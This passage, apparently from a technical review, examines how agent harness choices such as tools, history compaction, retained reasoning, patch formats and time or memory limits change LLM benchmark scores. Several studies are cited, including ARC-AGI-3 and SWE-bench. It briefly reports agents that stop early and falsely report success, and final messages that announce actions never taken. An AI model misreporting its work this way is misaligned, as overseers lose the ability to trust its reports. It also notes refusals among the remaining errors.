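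SQL's advantage is easier to believe, because one query can count the open issues that mention "security", while an agent with file tools has to search thousands of files. An agent with both a shell and a database checked its queries against the files, so it consistently scored 100% but used about twice as many tokens as an agent with only SQL. None of the questions required the agents to write a file.

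### Small models

Small models show most clearly how an interface can stop a model before it does any useful work. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested four models, with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, in five harnesses on 18 tasks that each required producing files. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for three of the harnesses. Pi has tools for reading, writing and editing files, as well as bash. Mingbird, Wang and Huang's own harness, has more tools, plus rules that interrupt repeated calls.

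| Model size | mini-swe-agent (bash only) | Pi | Mingbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75B | 0.012 | 0.172 | 0.664 |
| 1.9B | 0.029 | 0.409 | 0.593 |
| 3.7B | 0.279 | 0.714 | 0.762 |
| 4.7B | 0.150 | 0.893 | 0.968 |

mini-swe-agent requires a bash command in a fixed format in every reply and ends the run after repeated violations, so the first column doesn't isolate the effect of having only a shell. Repeated violations ended 15 of 18 runs with the smallest model and 16 of 18 with the largest. They ended none with the 3.7B model, which comes from a different family, so size isn't the whole explanation.

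One run in Pi shows the effect of a missing tool. The 0.75B model tried to list a folder, but Pi has no tool for that, so the model used the shell. Its command failed because of how it wrote the path. It issued a listing command 274 times, nearly always in identical form, until the error messages filled the context window. The same model scored 0.786 on that task in Mingbird, which has a tool that takes the folder directly and also blocks repeated calls.

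A blocking rule may affect the score as much as a tool does. When Wang and Huang switched off only one such rule in Mingbird, the 0.75B model's average score fell by 0.411, and the model produced none of the required files on eight of the 18 tasks. They ran each task once per condition, and rerunning an unchanged configuration moved the small models' averages by up to 0.23, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

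Wang and Huang also cite Cho's *It's Not the Size* (2026) as evidence that a minimal shell can do worse than plain prompting. Cho's "minimal shell" is a pair of text labels around the prompt, not a command shell, and the model has no tools in either condition. With the labels, Gemma4 E2B completed 15 of 21 tasks instead of 16, and Qwen3.5 2B completed 18 instead of 20. LLaMA 3.2 improved from 9 to 17, though its two sets of runs took place in separate sessions. Cho ran each task once and one person scored the results, so a difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance. The experiment tests prompt format and is not evidence that a small model works better without tools than with a command shell.

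### Which models and tasks lose most

A sparse tool set lowers scores most for models that have not learned to work through the tools that remain. These are often small models, but size doesn't reliably predict the loss. Mistral-Medium-3.5 lost 23.2 points on SWE-bench when it had only bash, while the slightly smaller Nemotron-3 120B lost 1.6. A strong model that uses the shell well may lose nothing in a bash-only harness, but that skill doesn't help in a file-only harness, which has no shell.

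Scores are likely to fall most on tasks that depend on outside services, large collections of data or the behaviour of a running program. On repairs to existing code, scores can fall surprisingly little when the model can't run tests, as long as it can find the right place to edit.

None of these studies measured a frontier model with only read_file and write_file. Mak and colleagues removed the shell but supplied dozens of other tools, Goyal's file agent could search but did not have to write, and Lin and colleagues' agents kept their search and editing tools. Adding up the separate losses would not give a reliable estimate of a file-only agent's score, because one tool can make up for the absence of another. Lin and colleagues' agents edited a correct file in more than 95% of tasks even when they could not run the code, but they could still search for the file, which a file-only agent cannot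 do.

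## How lost history and reasoning change the score

Minimal harnesses with the same tools can differ in what information the model has when it chooses its next action, so a list of tools doesn't fully describe them. Two harnesses may both offer only read_file and write_file, but one sends the model its complete history at every step while the other deletes everything but the last few steps. They may also treat the model's private reasoning differently.

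### Why a simple loop runs out of room

A simple loop never removes anything from the history. Suppose the preamble (the instructions, task and tool descriptions) takes 2,000 tokens and each step adds 5,000. After n steps, the history contains

2,000 + 5,000 × n tokens.

A context window of 128,000 tokens has room for 25 steps, which bring the total to 127,000. In practice the run ends slightly earlier, because the window also has to hold the model's next reply. A file-only agent can fill the window much faster. Reading a 2,000-line file at 10 tokens a line and writing it back adds about 40,000 tokens, so three such edits nearly fill the window.

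When the window is full, a harness can do one of four things:

- stop the run, which usually means that the task fails
- drop the oldest messages, normally keeping the preamble
- blank out old tool output, leaving a short note where each result was
- compact the history, usually by having the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary

Dropping messages is simple, but the model may lose something it needs. A file-only agent that found a path by guessing at step 3 can't look it up at step 30 if the harness has deleted step 3. The model could save the path in a notes file with write_file, but this only helps if it does so before step 3 is deleted and the name of the notes file stays in its context.

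Blanking out tool output saves a lot of space because the output is often the longest part of a step. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 tokens in each step are tool output, and the harness replaces all but the five latest outputs with 50-token notes. After 25 steps, the history has 48,000 tokens instead of 127,000. The history still grows by about 1,050 tokens per step and fills the window after about 100 steps, so a long task may need compaction as well.

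### What managing the history is worth

Fan and colleagues measured these losses by running their four models, with the full set of tools, in context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. In one condition, the harness stopped with an error when the window overflowed. In the others, it blanked out old tool output, blanked it out but let the model retrieve the originals, summarised older history, or combined these methods in stages. The staged version blanked out old output once the history reached 60% of the usable window, and summarised only if the history still exceeded 85%.

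On SWE-bench Verified, the four managed versions beat the unmanaged one by an average of 35.7 percentage points with a window of 32,000 tokens, 15.9 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. On Terminal-Bench, the gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8 as the window grew. Most of the benefit came from preventing overflow. Averaged over the models, 78.7% of unmanaged SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest, while no runs overflowed with any of the four methods.

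The table gives SWE-bench pass rates without management and with the staged version.

| Model | 32k, unmanaged | 32k, staged | 128k, unmanaged | 128k, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% | 21.2% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4% | 42.2% | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 12.6% | 63.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

In the small unmanaged window, the 550B model had the lowest score of the four, below a model with about a twentieth of its parameters. Most runs in that window ended while the model was still locating the relevant code. A researcher using only this simple loop would have ranked the models almost entirely by how much they could finish before the window overflowed. The ranking is very different with a 128,000-token window, even without management.

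The choice between the managed versions had much less effect on the pass rate than on cost. Models rarely used the tool for retrieving blanked-out results, and it didn't improve accuracy on average. The staged version had the lowest average cost at every window size. With a 32,000-token window, blanking alone let the history grow to nearly the full window, so each call was expensive. For the 550B model on SWE-bench, blanking alone cost $2.57 per task, compared with $1.25 for summarising alone. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result for blanking. In its tests on software engineering agents, blanking old output halved the cost compared with leaving the history unchanged, and solved about as many tasks as summarising.

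*You don't need long context*, from November 2026, argues that compaction may often make a large context window unnecessary. It tests Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of long tasks, with and without compaction. With compaction, the model writes a summary whenever the history passes a threshold, between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens depending on the benchmark, and then continues in a fresh conversation with the original task and the summary. Compared with keeping the full history, this changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 points for Opus 4.5 and between −3.3 and +4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. For each model, at most 5 of the 22 configurations lost more than two points.

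An extreme version compacted the history after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2%, compared with 70.0% with the full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.4% to 82.4%. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.5 gained 4.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 3.3. The longest context in a typical run was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

These results fit well with the small gain Fan and colleagues found at 128,000 tokens, but may not extend to weaker models. Even with staged management, the 550B Nemotron model scored 10.2 points lower with a 32,000-token window than with a 128,000-token one, and Mistral scored 4.8 points lower. Frontier models may write better summaries, or they may need fewer steps and so lose less of their history.

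Some tasks also depend on exact details that a summary can't hold. *You don't need long context* gives the example of an agent that tosses a coin many times and later has to report the result of one particular toss. It proposes keeping the full record outside the context and letting the agent read selected parts. A file-only harness could do this with a log file, but only if read_file can return part of a file.

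### Whether reasoning survives from step to step

Many current models reason privately before they reply or call a tool. That reasoning may contain a plan, a rejected hypothesis or an explanation of an odd result. It is a separate part of the history, so a harness can keep every action and tool result but discard the reasoning.

Developers can't always read the reasoning their harness discards. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google encrypt the reasoning or a signature attached to it, while DeepSeek returns plain text. The harness has to send the encrypted block back unchanged or use an API feature that retains it. OpenAI recommends carrying reasoning forward, DeepSeek advises discarding it, and Anthropic's servers remove it from older turns but require it during the current series of tool calls. A harness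 that applies one rule to all models will therefore go against at least one provider's advice.

A "turn" here starts with a user's message and can include many tool calls. If a file-only agent makes 15 tool calls to complete one task, all 15 normally belong to the same turn. But if a harness extracts each action from an ordinary reply and sends the result as a new user message, the provider may treat every step as a new turn. Two loops that look nearly identical can therefore keep very different amounts of reasoning.

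Li and colleagues tested eight open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on tasks in which a user makes several requests and the model uses tools to answer them. They deleted the reasoning from earlier turns but kept the actions, results and reasoning of the current turn. Baichuan-M2-32B's score fell from 51.8% to 0.5%. Five models changed by no more than about three points, and R1-Distill-14B improved from 0.9% to 4.9%. Size did not predict the effect, since of the three models with 32 billion parameters, one gained 0.2 points, one lost 1.3 and Baichuan-M2-32B lost 51.3.

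The pass rate can also hide extra work. Qwen3-8B scored about the same with and without its old reasoning, but on one task it needed 410 tool calls instead of 6 for the same result. In a harness with a limit of 15 replies, a model like this could easily run out of replies.

Keeping old reasoning helps partly because the model doesn't have to work things out again, but that reasoning can become outdated. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B in a small file system where background events locked and unlocked files. The history reported each change but not the new state, so the model had to work out which files it could safely move. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock. When it reasoned before each command, the rate fell to about 2%, and keeping its earlier reasoning made almost no further difference.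 In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

The researchers then tested what happened when a file was locked after the model had correctly noted that it was unlocked. When Qwen3-8B did not reason before acting, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its old notes and in 10 of 75 without them. When it had the notes and also reasoned afresh, it still moved the file in 21 cases. Keeping earlier reasoning therefore does not replace reasoning about the current state.

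The results from standard benchmarks are also mixed:

- *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports that the official code for τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, removes all earlier reasoning. This lowered scores by 3–5 points compared with keeping the reasoning produced since the user's latest message.
- *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports consistent gains from keeping reasoning between tool calls, especially in software engineering and long searches.
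- *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found gains of about 2–5% for Qwen3 models on the same family of tasks that Li and colleagues used, where Li and colleagues found no gain.
- *SWE-AGILE* (2026) found a loss. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-8B solved 12.42% of tasks with all its old reasoning in the history and 15.83% without it.

Training probably explains some of the disagreement. MiniMax designed M2 to carry its reasoning forward, whereas Qwen3's chat format removes old reasoning by default. A model may benefit from old reasoning only if it was trained to use it. But the conflicting results for Qwen3 suggest that the task and the rest of the harness matter too.

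### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

The best-known dispute over these choices concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The model receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 25 public games and a semi-private set of 55 that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

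The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took and squares the result, with a cap for models that beat the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model needs 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. Uncompleted levels score zero, and later levels count for more. A model that loses track of what it has learned and explores again therefore scores much lower, even if it eventually wins.

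ARC Prize originally gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The model could write notes in that reply, but the reply did not include its private reasoning. ARC Prize described this as testing without a harness, although the software that ran the games was a very small harness. Every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched.

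In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI examined some of the model's attempts and described two ways the harness hindered it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded all private reasoning after each action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

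OpenAI then ran the public games again, keeping the model's reasoning and compacting older history instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. It did not publish a separate score for each change, so we don't know how much each one contributed.

The correct comparison for 38.3% is 13.3%, since both come from the public games. The official 7.8% comes from different games. ARC Prize's statements about which games are harder conflict. Its April report describes the private games as significantly harder, while its *Official Testing Policy* states that the public games are harder than the semi-private set. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games.

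The Decoder's news article *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the official 30.2% of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. The two scores come from different models, harnesses and games, so comparing them can't show which model is better.

### Is a shared interface fair?

ARC Prize wanted to measure how a general system handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for. Its human testers had no instructions, practice or outside tools, and it wanted to test models in a similar way. A common interface also keeps a developer's knowledge of the games from affecting the score through the harness. This concern was justified, because harnesses that researchers built around a few of the games could fail completely on others.

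OpenAI objects that the common interface removed features its models normally have. It trains them to reason before each action with their earlier reasoning still in the history, and it runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, which also compact conversations that get too long. In OpenAI's view, a test without these features is a poor measure of how well the model works in real use. This argument is strong for anyone choosing a model for a product, but weaker for someone who wants to know which model copes best when it has to keep its own notes.

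François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but did not object to general API settings that were available to all users and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. That standard allows retained reasoning and compaction, since neither contains any hint about the games. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable as long as testers report the settings and cost.

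The parity problem remains, because each company's compaction is its own software. If one model scores higher than another when each runs with its provider's settings, the difference may come from better summaries or from better reasoning about the game. The comparison is fair between the two services as customers can use them, but it doesn't isolate the models. ARC Prize predicted in April that the best general ideas from harness research would end up behind the providers' APIs. As that happens, a tester who wants a plain model will find it harder to decide which features to turn off.

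### The GPT-6 Astra results

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under both conditions in September 2026, this time on the same semi-private games. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows the scores and rounded costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons.

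| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

At maximum effort, the Adapter raised the score by 35.9 points and lowered the cost by about a third, and it was cheaper at every other effort level too. Its best score, 99.9%, came at high effort, but ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so the small differences between Adapter scores are poor evidence about which effort level is best. The gap between the two harnesses is too large and consistent to dismiss for that reason.

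In the bottom row, with reasoning effort set to "none", the Adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points, even though there should be little or no private reasoning to retain. If that setting does switch private reasoning off, most of this gain must come from compaction or another difference in how the Adapter handles the history. In the Standard harness, "none" scored higher than "low", possibly because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

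ARC Prize decided to publish scores from both harnesses in future and label each score with its harness, without concluding that either harness was the right one. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and the Adapter measures what a model can do with the history features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize still holds that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

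The labels matter because unlabelled scores had already misled people. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize has not applied its rule everywhere. The summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% in the same column without naming the harness. By late November 2026, the column included 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Scores that close to the maximum leave little room to compare the strongest models. Without harness labels, readers also can't tell whether these models would also do well with only their own notes.

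## How submission formats, time limits and computing resources change the score

A model can solve a task and still fail the benchmark because its solution doesn't reach the tests in a usable form, or because a time or memory limit ends the run too soon. In a pass rate, these failures can't be told apart from wrong answers. Some of them lower the score more than missing tools do, and they are often easier to fix.

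### Two ways to submit the same repair

SWE-bench grades a patch, which is a text file listing the changes to a project. A harness can have the model write the patch directly or edit the project's files. If the model edits the files, the runner (the benchmark software that starts and ends each attempt) can produce the patch by comparing them with the originals.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, measured how much the submission format affects the score. They gave 350 GitHub issues in eight programming languages to OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, using the same model, GLM 5.1, throughout and averaging the results over three runs. With the "bare adapter", the model had to write the patch as text. With the "full adapter", it edited the files through its tools and the runner extracted the patch.

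| | Bare adapter | Full adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 19.3% | 71.2% |
| Patches that failed to apply | 69.1% | under 1.5% |

The bare adapter's score badly underestimates GLM 5.1, and most of the 52-point gap probably comes from the format. With the bare adapter, only 30.9% of the patches applied, and about 62% of those solved the task (19.3 / 30.9). If the rejected patches had been equally good, the bare adapter would have scored about 62%. The remaining nine points may have other causes, since with the full adapter the model also changed real files instead of describing the changes.

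### Why models write invalid patches

The usual patch format is the unified diff. This hypothetical one corrects a shop's discount rule:

```
--- a/pricing.py
+++ b/pricing.py
@@ -12,3 +12,3 @@
 def discount(total):
-    if total > 100:
+    if total >= 100:
         return 10
```

The third line means that the change starts at line 12 and covers three lines of the old file and three of the new one. Lines without a plus or minus sign are context and must match the file. If the model writes "12,4" instead of "12,3", the version-control program Git rejects the patch, even though the correction is right.

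Valente ran into this problem while building Ark, a small agent for teaching and research that submits its work as a diff (*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, 2026). Ark now recalculates the line counts before it applies a patch. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) gives two more examples from real projects. A patch from Kimi K2.7-Code failed because of one extra blank line in the context, and one from Qwen3.7-Max failed because it left out the "a/" and "b/" before the file names.

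Line numbers seem to be the hardest part of writing a diff. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write its edits in several formats. Across five tests, it solved an average of 57.1% of the problems when it rewrote the whole code and 33.2% when it wrote unified diffs, which locate changes by line number, even though the software that applied them ignored wrong line counts. It solved 54.4% with diffs that located each change by the surrounding text.

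A patch that fails to apply may still be wrong after its format is fixed. In *LLVM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to the LLVM compiler, only 35.77% of the incorrect patches could be applied, and many of those failed to compile. So fixing the format of the others might have recovered few solutions.

### Letting the runner collect the changes

In Claw-SWE-Bench's standard procedure, the runner compares the project with its original version after every run, even if the run timed out or ended in an error. It removes known leftovers that aren't part of the solution and writes the patch for the grader. The model's final message doesn't affect the result.

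This procedure also suits a file-only harness, because write_file changes a real file that the runner can compare with the original. Other submission rules would put such a harness at a disadvantage. In the SWE-bench loop of EvalScope, an evaluation framework, the agent submits by printing a fixed marker followed by its diff. An agent with bash can have Git produce the diff, which avoids miscounted lines, though it still has to reach that step before the run ends. A file-only agent would have to write the diff itself.

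### Unfinished runs can contain correct solutions

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested whether a model performs better in its own company's harness than in a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each of 80 private tasks twice in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and twice in deepagents, a harness that works with models from different companies. GPT-5.5 attempted each task twice in OpenAI's Codex SDK and twice in deepagents. Two other models attempted each task once in deepagents. The software cancelled any run that reached 1,200 seconds and graded whatever patch existed.

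| Model and harness | Pass rate | Planned runs | Reached time limit | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, native | 48.8% | 160 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8, deepagents | 50.0% | 160 | 32 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5, native | 55.6% | 160 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.5, deepagents | 54.4% | 160 | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, deepagents | 44.9% | 80 | 12 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, deepagents | 19.7% | 80 | 29 | 5 |

Neither native harness had a clear advantage. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so a difference of several points either way is still possible. For Opus, the overall difference combines opposite results on two kinds of task. The native harness scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents on the 61 tasks from existing software projects and 23.7 points higher on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this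 split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs to be tested again.

The time limit affected the harnesses much more unequally. Of the 81 runs that reached it, 22 already contained a passing patch. Under a rule in an early design document for the study, timeouts would have counted as failures. Deepagents with Opus would then lose 11 of its 80 passing runs and fall to 43.1%, and the native harness would lead it by more than five points instead of trailing by one, even though the patches would be the same.

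Some benchmarks use the stricter rule. *MathlibPR* (2026) counts any run that times out as invalid and does not recover partial output. This makes sense for testing whether an agent can finish unattended, since a user waiting for the agent gains little from a correct patch that it hasn't declared finished. Arjmandi advises reporting the solve rate together with how the runs ended and how long they took. With Opus, the median completed run took 596 seconds in deepagents and 392 in the native harness. Based on recorded usage, deepagents also cost about 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The Opus cost comparison is uncertain because some usage records are missing.

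Agents often keep working long after they have solved the task, which helps explain the passing patches in cancelled runs. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the patch after every step and later ran the benchmark's tests on each version. When Qwen3-Coder solved a task in SWE-bench Verified, its first correct patch came at a median of step 30, but the run continued to a median of step 48. Across the main experiments, the median share of steps that came after the first correct patch in successful runs ranged from 35% to 60%. The agents spent most of these steps checking their work and exploring the project. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, later edits broke it and the run failed.

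### Slow harnesses and short time limits

Under equal time limits, a minimal harness can score lower just because it is slower, even if it would do as well with more time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex with Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own simple harness. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. With limits up to 32 times as long, that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5.

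Whole-file writing could make a file-only harness slow as well. Suppose a model produces 50 tokens a second and has to rewrite a file of 20,000 tokens to change one line. That takes

20,000 / 50 = 400 seconds,

so three such edits would use up Arjmandi's whole limit of 1,200 seconds.

Some failures near the end of a long task aren't caused by the time limit. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. The agents usually stopped early and reported success, so these runs can't show whether a longer limit would have helped.

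One solution is to set the time limit so high that it rarely affects the score. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and frontier models now rarely or never time out. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the output-token limit.

### Memory and processor limits

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, an experiment in which a Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six computing resource settings, with the harness and tasks unchanged. The tightest setting strictly enforced each task's recommended processor power and memory, and the loosest had no cap.

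Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit at which the system kills it. At the tightest setting, the limit equalled the guaranteed amount, so a brief spike in memory could end a run. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks at this setting, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a cap.

Allowing up to three times the recommended resources changed the pass rate by no more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Going from three times to no cap raised it by almost 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. The extra resources let the agent solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight limit, the installation ran out of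 memory before the model had written any of its solution, while models that used only Python's standard library could continue.

Scores differed by 6 points between the tightest and loosest settings. On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

A file-only agent runs no programs, so a memory limit can hardly affect it before the final tests. The same limit may stop an agent with a shell from installing packages or running a large test suite. Comparing the two under tight limits could therefore make a shell look less useful than it is.

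Anthropic advises benchmark developers to specify the guaranteed resources and the hard limit separately for each task. The hard limit should be high enough to absorb brief spikes in resource use, but not so high that it raises scores by more than chance variation. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended resources met both conditions. Anthropic also recommends repeating tests at different times and on different days, and being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations.

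### Sorting the failures

A researcher can find out how much of a low score is due to these problems by sorting the failures into wrong solutions, lost submissions, limits reached and infrastructure faults. The order of the checks matters. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) uses a fixed set of rules that looks for errors such as timeouts before it asks whether the run solved the task. Those rules would label a cancelled run with a passing patch as a timeout. It is safer to begin with the grading:

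1. **Grade every run as it ended**, including cancelled ones. Count those that pass as solved, and record how they ended.
2. **Infrastructure fault:** look for failures outside the agent, such as a container that didn't start or an outage at the model provider. Repeat these runs, up to a maximum set in advance. Arjmandi allowed two retries.
3. **Lost submission:** look for patches that failed to apply, or that were empty although the model had changed files. Recover the work and grade it again. If it passes, the model had solved the task and the submission process lost the solution. If it fails, continue with the next two checks.
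4. **Limit reached:** check whether the run used up its time, steps, tokens, context window or memory.
5. **Wrong solution:** the agent stopped by itself, and its work reached the tests and failed them.

An error message alone may not make clear that a run hit a limit. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also looks for runs that lasted within about 5% of the allowed time, and for final messages that announce an action the agent never took. It can count a run as having both a timeout and a wrong answer. Repeating some of these runs with a higher limit can show whether the timeout or the wrong answer mattered more.

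Researchers also disagree about what a timeout means. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) classes timeouts as infrastructure problems "unrelated to agent capability". But an agent can cause a timeout by choosing a slow method or repeating the same command for an hour, so runs that hit a limit need their own category.

A model may fail a task because the tests are faulty. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, some of which had tests that rejected valid solutions. On one task, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after they repaired its tests. If nearly every model fails a task, a researcher should check the tests before counting those runs as wrong solutions.

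Reports should give the share of runs in each category alongside the pass rate. DeepSeek V3.2's score of 19.7% in Arjmandi's study does not measure programming ability alone, because only 14 of its 80 runs finished normally. Another 29 reached the time limit, 30 ended in agent errors and 7 failed because of infrastructure faults. Assigning the 30 agent errors to the right categories would require reading their logs.

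Excluding runs also changes the score. The 19.7% pass rate leaves out runs without a clear pass or fail, and counting all 80 planned runs lowers it to 17.5%. Buchanan and colleagues removed infrastructure errors, which made up about 27% of the original runs, before analyzing failures.

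## How minimal and production harnesses compare on the same model

Users choose an agent harness as a whole, with its tools, instructions and limits, and researchers disagree about how much this choice matters. Some argue that it often matters more than the choice of model, while others expect the gap between simple and complex harnesses to shrink as models improve. Most direct comparisons from 2026 found that strong models solve about as many tasks in a bash-only harness as in a production one, although the cost can differ several times over. Other comparisons found a difference in the number of tasks solved, and in a few the difference was very large.

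### The binding constraint thesis

Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness is often the stronger influence, and call this the "Binding Constraint Thesis". They limit it to long tasks, which need many steps of tool use and error recovery, and to frontier models of similar ability.

They reason that a model can correct a mistake only if the harness returns some evidence of it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it still depends on the harness to learn about the ones it does make. So they don't expect better models to make good harnesses unnecessary.

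Zhang and colleagues cite public results from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other in a shared harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it moved to Claude Code. Different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, so they also ran their own experiment, with three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness kept the whole history and returned raw errors. The improved one compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried failed calls. The full one also checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state. The table gives average pass rates over two runs.

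| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

To compare the effects of harness and model, Zhang and colleagues calculate the variance of each model's scores across harnesses and of each harness's scores across models. GLM-5.1's scores, for example, average 58.2% across harnesses, with a variance of 29.6. The average variance across harnesses is 18.5, which is 7.8 times the average variance across models, 2.4.

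The ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on the models and harnesses compared, and the researchers don't present it as universal. They chose three models for their nearly equal coding scores on a public leaderboard, and they designed the harnesses to differ. The scores in the table are also low for SWE-bench Verified. Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of the full benchmark in mini-swe-agent, which has none of the full harness's checks. This is only a rough comparison because the models and task samples differ, but it suggests that something other than missing checks lowered the scores, possibly the limit of 50 steps per task.

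### The Agent Complexity Law

Dai and colleagues propose an "Agent Complexity Law": as the model improves, the performance gap between simple and sophisticated agents shrinks until it is negligible. Their evidence includes these pass rates for four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands is the most elaborate of the four, and Lita-mini has only a terminal.

| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Lita | Lita-mini |
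|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.0% | 23.9% | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.6% | 39.6% | 35.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.0% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.8% | 67.6% | 62.6% | 55.2% |

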